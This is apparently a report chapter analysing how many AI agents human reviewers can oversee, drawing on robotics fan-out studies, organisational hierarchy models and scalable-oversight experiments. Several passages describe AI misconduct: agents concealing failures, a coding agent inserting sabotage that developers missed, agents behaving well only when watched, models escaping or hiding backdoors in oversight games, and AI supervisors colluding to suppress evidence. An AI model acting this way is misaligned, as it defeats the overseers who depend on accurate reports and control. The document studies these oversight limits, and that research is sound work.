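Counts of agent actions or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) have the same limitation. They measure activity, most of which may never reach a reviewer. If the number of agents doubles in a year while the share of actions escalated to reviewers falls by 30% and reviews take 10% longer, the five reviewers' load grows by 54% (2 × 0.7 × 1.1 = 1.54). If the share escalated halved every year, activity could double every year without adding to the load, but whether that would be safe depends on what the filter missed.

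Naito's argument also applies only to fields where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, a person or organisation is accountable, and anyone can submit work. A company that runs its own agents doesn't meet the last condition, because it decides how many to run. For such a company, the theorem gives the date by which managers must stop adding agents or change how they review them.

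### Why task length doesn't measure oversight load

AI models' ability to complete long tasks is growing faster than most of these counts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models' time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. If oversight load grew that fast, the five reviewers would reach their limit in about five weeks.

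A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes successfully half the time. METR (2026) warns in a January note that this is not how long an AI can work independently, since models usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't include how many tasks people give to agents, how many of the results need review, or how long each review takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the trend may not apply to an agent that handles invoices.

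Longer tasks could raise or lower the reviewers' load. According to the January note, even if an AI needs half as many human interventions, it will probably fail in more complex ways, and each intervention will take more work. Suppose the five reviewers' cases fall from 120 an hour to 60, but each takes five minutes instead of two. The load rises from 240 minutes an hour to 300, and the team reaches its limit with half as many cases. If each case took three minutes, the load would fall to 180. To find out which happens, someone has to time the reviewers.

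### Limiting the inflow

An institution can also limit how much work it admits. Naito proposes capping reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week, and limiting how many items each verified person may submit. A score based on countable features, such as pages, claims and references, would identify unusually heavy submissions, and whoever submits one would have to give up some of their own time to get it admitted. In Naito's illustration, they wait at an office for two hours or more per submission. Naito doesn't recommend this method, because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away. But Naito prefers requiring time to charging a fee, which a wealthy submitter could easily pay.

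The cap protects reviewers from overload but doesn't add capacity, so if demand keeps compounding, the institution must either admit a shrinking share of it or let the backlog grow. After three doublings, the five reviewers' load is 6.4 times their capacity, so they can admit at most 16% of it. The cap's advantage over unlimited intake, where hurried reviews hide the shortage, is that people can see it and argue about who should wait.

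Submitters will also adapt. A limit on the number of items gives them a reason to put more into each one, which raises L while V stays the same. Patent fees have had a similar effect. According to research that Naito cites, after the European Patent Office introduced extra claim fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

Naito simulated the proposal with growth rates and other parameters drawn at random from assumed ranges. In the median case, load exceeded capacity after five years with hiring and training alone, and after eight years when the submission limit and the score were added. If submitters learned to get around the score within about six years, the combination kept load within capacity for longer than hiring and training alone in fewer than half of the cases.

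When time per item didn't grow, the simulated limits kept load within capacity for the full 30 years. This follows from the assumptions that every institution started with a utilisation of at most 0.5 and that the limit let volume at most double, so load could never exceed the initial capacity. The same limit would let the five reviewers' utilisation rise from 0.8 to 1.6, which is above their capacity.

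### arXiv's two-paper cap

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement reported by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time by sending many low-quality papers. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks.

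Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. Growth of 40% a year is about 2.8% a month. We can't tell from one month's figure whether the cap slowed growth a little or did nothing, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

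A limit per person doesn't fix the total, because arXiv doesn't limit how many people may submit. With at most two papers each, 42,152 submissions need at least 21,076 submitters. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. Naito assumes that a binding limit on submissions ends growth in volume, which is true only if the number of submitters also stops growing.

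The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap achieved its purpose. If the cap kept out the papers that took the most time to moderate, moderators' workload could have fallen while submissions rose. Tickets, moderation hours and delays in October would be better evidence.

Avasthi objects to the policy itself because it ties the amount of science that enters the record to how much time volunteer moderators have, rather than to how much science people do. Rejected papers also count towards the limit of two. Any inflow limit that works will keep out some good papers.

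### Limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026). They argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that the proposal doesn't specify where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

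A capability limit could keep each case simple enough for people to judge. It wouldn't by itself limit the number of cases, because companies could run any number of copies of a model below the threshold.

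## How many AI agents can one person supervise?

In studies of people supervising robots and software agents, the number one person can supervise ranges from about three to more than 100. Interpreting any of these numbers requires knowing what the person has to do for each agent and how long that takes. At the low end, a software developer with three coding agents answers each agent's questions, while at the high end, a commander with 100 robots gives orders to whole groups and rarely follows a single robot.

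### Counting relationships

Managers call the number of subordinates that one supervisor handles the span of control. In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas argued that a manager's job grows much faster than this number, because the manager also has to deal with relationships among the subordinates. For n subordinates he counted

n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

relationships. Five subordinates give 5 × (16 + 4) = 100. Of these, five are between the manager and one subordinate alone, and 20 are between one subordinate and another, counted in each direction. The other 75 are the manager's dealings with one subordinate while some of the others are present. A sixth subordinate raises the total to 222.

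By this formula, a person with 200 AI agents would have about 1.6 × 10⁶² relationships to manage. But the formula counts every relationship that could exist, and most of them may never take up any of the manager's time. For example, it gives 222 relationships for six subordinates, even if they run separate shops and never meet. At one minute a week each, those relationships would take the manager less than four hours, while at one hour each they would take 222 hours, more than the 168 in a week.

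### Fan-out

Researchers who study teams of people and robots measure time instead. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define a robot's neglect time as how long it can work without attention before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. The number of robots that one person can operate is the fan-out, roughly

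fan-out = neglect time / interaction time.

A robot that works alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of about ten. (Strictly, it is 11, because the operator can be helping one robot while ten others work.)

In the five-reviewer example, each agent escalates a case about every 100 minutes, and a review takes two minutes. One person can therefore handle 100/2 = 50 agents. Five people can handle 250, the same limit as in the queue model, and fewer if they have to answer promptly.

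The calculation assumes that the reviewer can start on a new case immediately. If it takes two more minutes to put the last case aside and work out what the next agent is doing, each case takes four minutes and the fan-out drops from 50 to 25. The team of five can then handle only 125 agents, so its utilisation with 200 would be 1.6.

Switching time also limits the benefit of faster reviews. If a better screen cut the review from two minutes to one, the fan-out would rise only from 25 to 33, because the two minutes of switching would remain. Reviewing several cases from the same agent together helps more. With three cases per switch, the reviewer spends eight minutes on every 300 minutes of an agent's work, which gives a fan-out of about 37. However, the first case has to wait until the third arrives.

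Robots also lose time while they wait for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting to the interaction time in the formula. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another drone, needs time to reorient, or hasn't noticed that the drone needs help. Not all of this waiting takes up the operator's time, but a drone that waits too long may miss its target or crash, so it makes sense to include the wait.

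In their simulation, including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when the software acted by itself and people handled only exceptions, the reduction was 36%. The same reductions would bring the reviewer's 50 agents down to about 16 and 32. According to MIT course slides, the experiment had only 12 participants, so three people tested each of the four levels of automation.

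### How many drones can a pilot follow?

The fan-out formula has had some success in predicting the point at which additional robots stop being useful, but that point depends heavily on the task. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested people directing simulated robots in a search. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots in those tests levelled off at about eight. The 2014 paper's own experiments used large swarms of simple robots, and in some tasks the benefit never levelled off.

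The same robot's fan-out can vary widely between tasks. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) records how much help one robot needed while it practised handling four different objects. A person intervened for 21 seconds in 2,472 seconds of work with a disk, and for 42 seconds in 1,365 with a test tube. The formula gives a fan-out of about 118 for the disk and 32 for the test tube. Nobody tested a person with that many robots, and these averages don't account for several robots needing help at once.

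In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) calculated a fan-out and then tested people with numbers of drones below and above it. In their simulation, drones photographed buildings by themselves, but a pilot had to launch them after charging, steer them when they lost their GPS signal and send them to new walls. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6.

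Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. The researchers paused the simulation three times per session, hid the display and asked the pilots what the drones were doing. A score of 1 means every answer was right.

| Drones | Awareness of drones' status | Points photographed per drone | Total points photographed | Workload, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
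| 5 | 0.86 | 39.6 | 198 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 38.2 | 382 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 32.1 | 482 | 6.3 |

The prediction looks about right if judged by output alone. Each drone achieved almost as much in a fleet of ten as in a fleet of five, and noticeably less in a fleet of 15. But part of that decline may have occurred because few points were left to photograph, as the fleet of 15 had photographed about 90% of the buildings' 532 points.

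The limit is lower when judged by the pilots' awareness. Most of the loss in awareness came between five and ten drones, before the fleet reached its calculated fan-out. The number of photographs was still nearly doubling over that range, so a manager who looked only at that number would have missed the loss. The pilots also changed how they worked. One said that with few drones he could plan which buildings to finish first, but with many he could only try to keep them all safe. Another called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely.

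A person's workload also depends on how many drones they were watching before. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload. After a small reduction in the number of drones, they tended to rate their workload at least as high as was usual for the new number. This effect disappeared after a large change. The differences were modest, and software could easily detect a missing drone, but the results suggest that taking two agents away from an overloaded reviewer may bring little immediate relief.

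### One commander and 100 robots

The largest numbers come from OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that developed swarms of small drones and ground robots for use in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person clearly can. At the final exercise in November 2021, two commanders took turns directing swarms through a mock town at Fort Campbell. The swarms included up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles.

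The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a miniature of the town. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan that divided the work among groups of robots. The commander started the plan's phases and gave further orders, such as to inspect a particular building. Software could choose suitable robots and plan their routes. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

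Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. It classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Directing a swarm in virtual reality is largely visual work, but the researchers couldn't fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so they took the visual part of the workload from a model of a different task. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and worked on the project for four years, so a newcomer might find the job much harder.

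The commanders also had help from team members who watched for safety problems in the field and changed the drones' batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists the staff of the other team at the exercise, which brought 274 vehicles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who looked after the vehicles' condition, a field operations officer, and eight or nine support staff. That is about one person for every 21 to 23 vehicles.

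OFFSET shows that one person can direct many robots by treating them as a few groups. If 100 robots work in six groups, the commander has six things to follow, and the fan-out formula applies to the groups. This works when losing a few robots does little harm. During the exercise, missions continued even after simulated enemies disabled large numbers of vehicles. A company could direct 100 agents in the same way if they were all checking product descriptions for spelling mistakes. It would be a poor way to oversee 100 agents that make payments, because one bad payment does damage even if the other 99 agents work perfectly.

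### Developers with several coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents usually run far fewer than 50. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at their own research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, although one also described handing small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

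One developer said that with five or six agents, he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. If six agents fill one person's time, each needs about ten minutes of attention an hour, compared with only 1.2 minutes in the five-reviewer example.

Even these developers can't be reading everything. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five. They also cite an Anthropic report that one user request leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output. Reading 3,200 words takes more than 13 minutes at an ordinary speed, so a developer who read all of it would fall behind a single agent that finished each request in ten minutes.

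The interviews also provide examples of the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell describe. Developers switched between windows and found that an agent had stopped some time earlier to ask a question. Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but developers missed them more consistently than any other signal.

Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, records each agent's work and shows which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 developers, who each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six others without it.

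| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.6 | 4.0 |

The developers got much more done, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They also didn't have to review any code, so the experiment measures how many agents a person can keep busy. The number would probably be lower if the same person had to check the results.

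There is little evidence about how the quality of work changes with the number of agents a person supervises. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version. The other 56% wasn't necessarily faulty, because developers also discard code for other reasons, such as changing their minds. The figure also doesn't separate people who ran one agent from people who ran five. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give the same people different numbers of agents and count the mistakes that remain after review.

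### Errors that no agent reports

Fan-out assumes that an agent needs no attention unless it asks for it. This is usually safe with a robot that gets stuck against a wall, because the operator can see that it has stopped. But a software agent can make a mistake and continue with no sign of doubt. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents' reports sometimes conceal failures, and that people who review only the output miss some kinds of error.

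The reviewer with 50 agents in the earlier example is responsible for 3,000 actions an hour and sees only the 30 that the software escalates. If one in 1,000 of the others is harmful, the reviewer misses about three harmful actions an hour. These add nothing to the reviewer's workload, so they don't affect the fan-out, which would be infinite for an agent that never escalated anything. If an update makes the software escalate half as often without making the agents more accurate, the fan-out doubles to 100, and a reviewer who takes on 100 agents will miss at least twice as many harmful actions.

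People are not good at catching such errors unprompted. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted sabotage. When a monitoring program displayed a warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code. Sabotage may be harder to spot than an ordinary mistake because the agent can disguise it, but the researchers said most of the failures happened because developers barely reviewed the code.

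A more complete calculation would include the time needed to look for unreported errors. If the reviewer also spent two minutes inspecting each agent's work every 20 minutes, each agent would take up 12 minutes in every 100 instead of two. The fan-out would fall from 50 to about eight, even without any switching time.

### Agents that affect one another

The formula also assumes that each additional agent adds the same amount of work. This is roughly true if the agents are independent, but two coding agents may edit the same file, or one may rely on a result that another is about to change. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents working together can fail because one doesn't pass on information that another needs, or because the other doesn't ask for it.

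Suppose each pair of agents in the example clashes once every 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, and sorting out a clash takes the reviewer two minutes. With N agents, the share of the reviewer's time in use is

0.02N + 0.001 × N(N − 1)/2.

The first term is the work from ordinary reviews, and the second is the work from clashes between agents. With 50 agents, ordinary reviews would fill one reviewer's time, and clashes among the 1,225 pairs would require another 1.2 reviewers. One person can handle both kinds of work for at most 29 agents. Graicunas was right that relationships among subordinates can overwhelm a supervisor, but the effect depends on how often those relationships create work and how long that work takes.

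Eleven of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed divided their code and tasks so agents wouldn't interfere with each other. One who let agents overlap spent longer reconciling their changes than doing the tasks one after another would have taken. Separation matters even more when a company adds reviewers. If 58 agents all share the same files, the formula gives a workload of 2.8, so two reviewers with 29 agents each can't keep up. If the company splits the agents into two groups of 29 that never affect each other, two reviewers are enough.

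## Do layers of supervisors increase oversight capacity?

A person who can supervise only eight agents can still be responsible for hundreds by supervising other supervisors. If every supervisor has a span of control of s, and there are n layers of supervisors counting the person at the top, that person is responsible for sⁿ agents. With a span of eight, one layer covers 8 agents, two cover 64 and three cover 512.

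Layers of supervisors don't save work. If each supervisor oversees eight subordinates, 512 agents require 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 supervisors, or one for every seven agents, which is slightly worse than one person overseeing eight agents directly. A company saves human time only if AI systems do the lower supervisors' jobs, which would leave one human in charge of 72 AI supervisors and 512 agents. But that human would give orders and receive reports mostly through intermediaries, any of which could make mistakes.

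### Control loss

Economists have studied this problem to explain why companies don't grow forever. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, assumed that each layer carries out only a share α of what the layer above intends, so αⁿ of the original intention survives n layers and the rest is control loss. If α is 0.9, about 73% survives three layers. According to Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, Williamson was partly motivated by experiments in which people passed information along a chain. Some of it was lost, although each person was satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

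A simplified version of the model shows why there is a best number of layers. Suppose an agent that does exactly what the person at the top intends produces a value of v, and each agent costs c, including its share of supervision. This cost hardly depends on the number of layers, because there is always about one supervisor for every seven or eight agents. The net value is then

sⁿ(vαⁿ − c).

Another layer multiplies the number of agents by s but reduces the value of each. At first the increase in numbers matters far more. Once vαⁿ is close to c, however, each agent contributes almost nothing, and one more layer turns the gain into a loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best n:

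αⁿ = (c/v) × ln s / ln(αs).

With s = 8, v = 1 and c = 0.5, the net value is:

| Layers | Agents | Net value if α = 0.9 | Net value if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 64 | 20 | **9** |
| 3 | 512 | 117 | 6 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 639 | −370 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 2,965 | −5,647 |
| 6 | 262,144 | **8,242** | −62,352 |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | −45,515 | −0.6 million |

The best number of layers drops from six to two when each layer carries out 80% of its instructions instead of 90%.

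This calculation treats control loss as work left undone, which understates the problem for oversight because an agent that departs from its instructions may do damage. Suppose departures do h times as much harm as the same amount of faithful work does good. If we ignore running costs, the net value is proportional to sⁿ(αⁿ − h/(1 + h)), so h/(1 + h) replaces c/v. With α = 0.9, the best number of layers is still six when h = 1, but it falls to one when h = 4. If h is more than nine, even a single layer does more harm than good.

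Williamson also considered a version in which α falls as the span grows, because each subordinate gets less attention. The formula is α = exp(−ks²). If k is such that a span of eight gives α = 0.9, a company with 4,096 agents has these options:

| Span | Layers | Supervisors | Intention that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 85% |
| 8 | 4 | 585 | 66% |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 28% |

Removing layers makes control loss worse in this model because the remaining supervisors have too many subordinates. A different formula could reverse this result. Mookherjee points out that the model assumes control loss without explaining where it comes from.

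### Does control loss have to build up?

*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) derives control loss from employees' incentives. In its model, supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates, so a supervisor with more subordinates is less likely to check any one of them. An employee caught idling loses pay for the time not worked, while everyone else receives full pay.

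Whether this limits the company's size depends on whether employees know when someone is checking them. If they do, they work only at those times. An owner who spends 40 hours a week checking supervisors gets 40 hours of supervision from them, which produces 40 hours of work. Adding more layers of supervisors increases the number of employees but not the amount of work done.

If employees can't tell when someone is checking, one supervisor can keep several of them working. The company can then give supervisors the same pay as workers and the same chance of being checked, so that supervisors make the same effort. Each new layer is as well supervised as the last, so control loss doesn't build up. Calvo and Wellisz prove that profit then grows without limit as the company adds layers, provided that a company with one layer is more profitable than an owner who works alone.

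*Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) combined this model with Williamson's. As Mookherjee explains, Qian multiplies the company's revenue by the effort of the workers and of every layer of managers. If everyone works at 90% of full effort, revenue per worker falls by a tenth with each layer, as in Williamson's model, which limits the company's size. If people can work only fully or not at all, everyone works fully and the limit disappears. The limit depends on the assumption that managers' effort affects revenue directly, not only through the effort of their subordinates, and Mookherjee objects that Qian doesn't explain why it would.

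AI agents don't work for wages, so the argument about pay may not apply to them. The argument about timing is more relevant. If an agent behaves well only when it can tell a supervisor is reading its logs, more layers of predictable checks won't improve its behaviour the rest of the time. The model also assumes that supervisors honestly report what they find.

### Passing up exceptions

In Williamson's hierarchy, orders pass down. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano described a hierarchy in which workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to someone more knowledgeable. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Such a hierarchy makes sense when nobody can tell who will be able to solve a problem until someone has tried it.

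Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, give the formula for the span. If workers solve a share z of their problems alone, and each request for help takes a fraction h of the time that a worker spends on a problem, one person can support

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. Suppose an agent spends an hour on each problem and a request takes six minutes, so h is 0.1. If the agents solve 80% of their problems, one person can support 50 of them. If a middle layer of AI systems solves three-quarters of what the agents can't, only 5% of the problems reach the person, who can then support 200.

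Nothing is lost between layers in this model, because a correctly solved problem needs no further attention. But it assumes that workers always know when they have failed, and software agents sometimes don't.

Ide and Talamàs also calculate how AI changes who does which job. An AI system with the knowledge of ordinary workers takes over routine work, and more people become problem-solvers. The most knowledgeable people switch to supporting AI agents, which leaves the remaining human workers with less knowledgeable help. An AI system with the knowledge of the problem-solvers pushes some human problem-solvers back into routine work. In both cases the most knowledgeable people gain. These results concern output and wages. The problem-solvers in the model give help but don't look for misconduct.

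AI that handles the first attempt also changes which cases people see. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *The Turing Valley*, study AI systems that are better than people at some things and worse at others. Each referral takes as long as a first attempt, so one person can serve 1/(1 − F) AI systems, where F is the share of problems that the AI solves. (The formula ignores queues, so the practical number is lower.)

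Suppose the AI solves 80 of every 100 problems and refers the other 20 to a person, who can solve 10 of them. One person can then serve five AI systems. If the AI learns to solve five more problems, that number rises to 6.7, whichever problems they are. But the person's success rate, which was 50%, falls to 33% (5 of 15) if the person could already solve those five, and rises to 67% (10 of 15) if neither could. A company that measured only the number of AI systems per person wouldn't know whether its reviewers were succeeding more often or less.

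### What reports lose on the way up

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what a supervisor can learn from reports. Let X be what an agent did, Y a supervisor's report on it, and Z a summary that a second supervisor writes from Y alone. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y),

which means that the summary can't contain more information about the agent's action than the report did. The proof writes the information that Y and Z together provide about X in two ways:

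I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

I(X;Z|Y) is the information about X that the summary Z adds for someone who has already read the report Y. It is zero because the summary was based only on the report. Since I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, I(X;Z) can't be greater than I(X;Y).

For example, suppose an action is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. The first supervisor in a chain misjudges it 11% of the time, and each later supervisor independently reverses the verdict they receive 11% of the time. The first report contains 0.50 bits about the action, the second 0.29 and the third 0.17. The third report is wrong 26% of the time. The person at the top can recover the lost information only from another source, such as the agent's log.

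Combining reports also takes time. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, models managers as information processors with limited capacity. He measures a hierarchy's efficiency by the number of managers it needs and the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

Suppose a supervisor can read one report at a time, either from an agent or from a colleague who has already combined several. After one reading, the supervisor has information about one agent. Each further reading can at most double that number, because at best it is a colleague's summary that covers as many other agents. After t readings, a supervisor can therefore have information about at most 2^(t−1) agents, so combining reports from n agents takes at least

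1 + log₂ n

readings, however many supervisors there are.

If each reading takes two minutes, 500 supervisors can combine reports from 1,000 agents in 11 successive readings, or 22 minutes. Ten supervisors need about 104 successive readings, or three and a half hours, and one person needs more than 33 hours. An error that doubles every ten minutes grows to about 4.6 times its original size in 22 minutes and about 1.8 million times in roughly three and a half hours. Layers therefore greatly reduce the delay compared with a single reader, but the delay still grows with the number of agents.

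In the fastest hierarchies in Radner's model, even the top manager reads some raw data, because that manager would otherwise be idle while waiting for reports (Garicano and Prat, 2011, *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*). In an oversight team, reading raw data would also give the top supervisor any information lost in summaries.

Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, find that as organisations grow, decisions at the top take account of more facts, but older ones, because of processing delays. Garicano and Prat infer that organisations in fast-changing conditions will have fewer layers, since even a perfect summary is of little use if the information is outdated.

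Another way to avoid the delay is to let the lower layers act. Telukunta and colleagues propose that each team run the complete oversight loop for its own agents, within limits set by the company. A team could then stop a faulty agent without waiting for a decision from above. The company would still have to supervise the teams. Telukunta and colleagues suggest measuring whether teams answer escalations on time and how well they perform in drills for overriding agents.

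### Can weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones?

So far the layers have increased the number of agents one person can supervise. They might also help people supervise agents more capable than any human. The plan is for a trusted AI system to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often this would work.

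They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent it. Their measure of skill is the Elo rating from chess, which turns a difference in points into a chance of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer)/400)).

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in every game, one as overseer and one as opponent. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one time in 11. The researchers then compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

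| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of higher general ability | Predicted success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five players identify a hidden opponent | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model hid in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
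| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseers improve, opponents don't | 9.4% |

The debate result is less encouraging than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were better at producing hidden flaws that worked, but those flaws were no harder to detect.

The percentages are extrapolations to a 400-point gap. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, and Engels and colleagues assumed that the trends continue in a straight line. They also told the models to deceive, and this may differ from deception learned in training. Their experiments date from early 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now.

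Using several steps divides the gap into smaller ones, but every step has to succeed. If general ability improves both sides equally, point for point, the chance that all n steps succeed is

p(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − g)/400)]^(−n),

where Δ is the total gap in general ability and g is the overseer's advantage when both sides are equally able. For a gap of 800 points:

| Steps | Success with no advantage | Success with an advantage of 400 points |
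|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step of oversight is best when catching deception is no easier than deceiving. When it is easier, intermediate steps can help, but too many reduce the chance of success. Even in the best case in the table, oversight fails two times out of three.

A company would also have to repeat the process as its models improved. If each repetition had a 99% chance of success and any failure were permanent, the chance of avoiding failure would fall to about half after 69 repetitions. With a 90% chance of success, it would fall to about half after seven.

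### When supervisors share the agents' mistakes

Multiplying the chances of success assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may not be. AI supervisors that check the same action may also make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or were trained on similar data.

Suppose agents take 10,000 harmful actions, and each supervisor alone misses 10% of them. If the supervisors' mistakes are independent, each new supervisor catches 90% of what the others missed. Now suppose that 5% of the harmful actions look harmless to every supervisor, for example because all the supervisors misunderstand the same rule. Each supervisor still misses 10% in total, so it misses about 5.3% of the other harmful actions, and these mistakes are independent.

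| Supervisors who check each action | Missed if mistakes are independent | Missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |
| 4 | 1 | 500 |

With three supervisors, the shared blind spot lets through 50 times as many harmful actions as independent mistakes would. Testing each supervisor separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each catches 90% of harmful actions in both cases. A better test would give the second supervisor only the harmful actions that the first one missed. The second supervisor would catch 90% of them if the mistakes were independent, but only 47% with the shared blind spot.

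A supervisor that is a copy of the agent is the extreme case. In Ide and Talamàs's 2023 model, no company would use the same AI system as both worker and problem-solver, because the second copy could solve only what the first had already solved. Real copies are somewhat more useful, since a second copy may catch a random slip or see evidence the first didn't have. But it will probably repeat mistakes that come from what both learned.

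Garicano and Prat describe a related result by Prat that teams should have similar members when their main task is to coordinate, as in an army, but members who see the world differently when their task is to search. Such members are less likely to overlook the same thing. Checking for harmful actions is a kind of search, so a company has good reason to use different AI models as supervisors, even if one model has the best average score.

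Adding supervisors also blocks more legitimate actions if all of them must approve each action. If three supervisors each independently reject 5% of harmless actions, together they block about 14%. In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared this arrangement with one in which approval from any single evaluator is enough. With three supervisors, the second arrangement would almost eliminate wrongful refusals, but a harmful action would pass unless all three rejected it. If each independently caught 90% of harmful actions, about 27% would get through.

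Supervisors may also hide what they find. Jean Tirole showed in 1986 that a worker can gain by bribing a supervisor to suppress evidence, and that the owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for disclosing it. AI systems may not respond to rewards as people do, but an AI supervisor that shared an agent's goals could suppress evidence without a bribe.

Mookherjee describes two models of how collusion depends on a company's structure. In one, by Datta, inconsistencies between the reports of successive layers deter collusion, but such inconsistencies become less likely as the company adds layers. In the other, by Tsumagari, supervisors have overlapping areas, so the company can check each one's reports against a neighbour's and grow wider instead of adding layers. If the neighbours were copies of the same AI model, however, their reports could agree even when both were wrong.

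## How much capacity do filtering, sampling and summaries add?

Extra supervisors cost money and may repeat one another's mistakes, so companies also try to oversee more with the reviewers they already have. Stafford Beer called this variety engineering and described two ways to do it. An organisation can attenuate variety, by reducing how much of it reaches the overseer, or amplify it, by making each of the overseer's responses apply to more cases.

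### Beer's two devices

The software in the five-reviewer example attenuates variety. The agents take 12,000 actions an hour, and the reviewers see 120.

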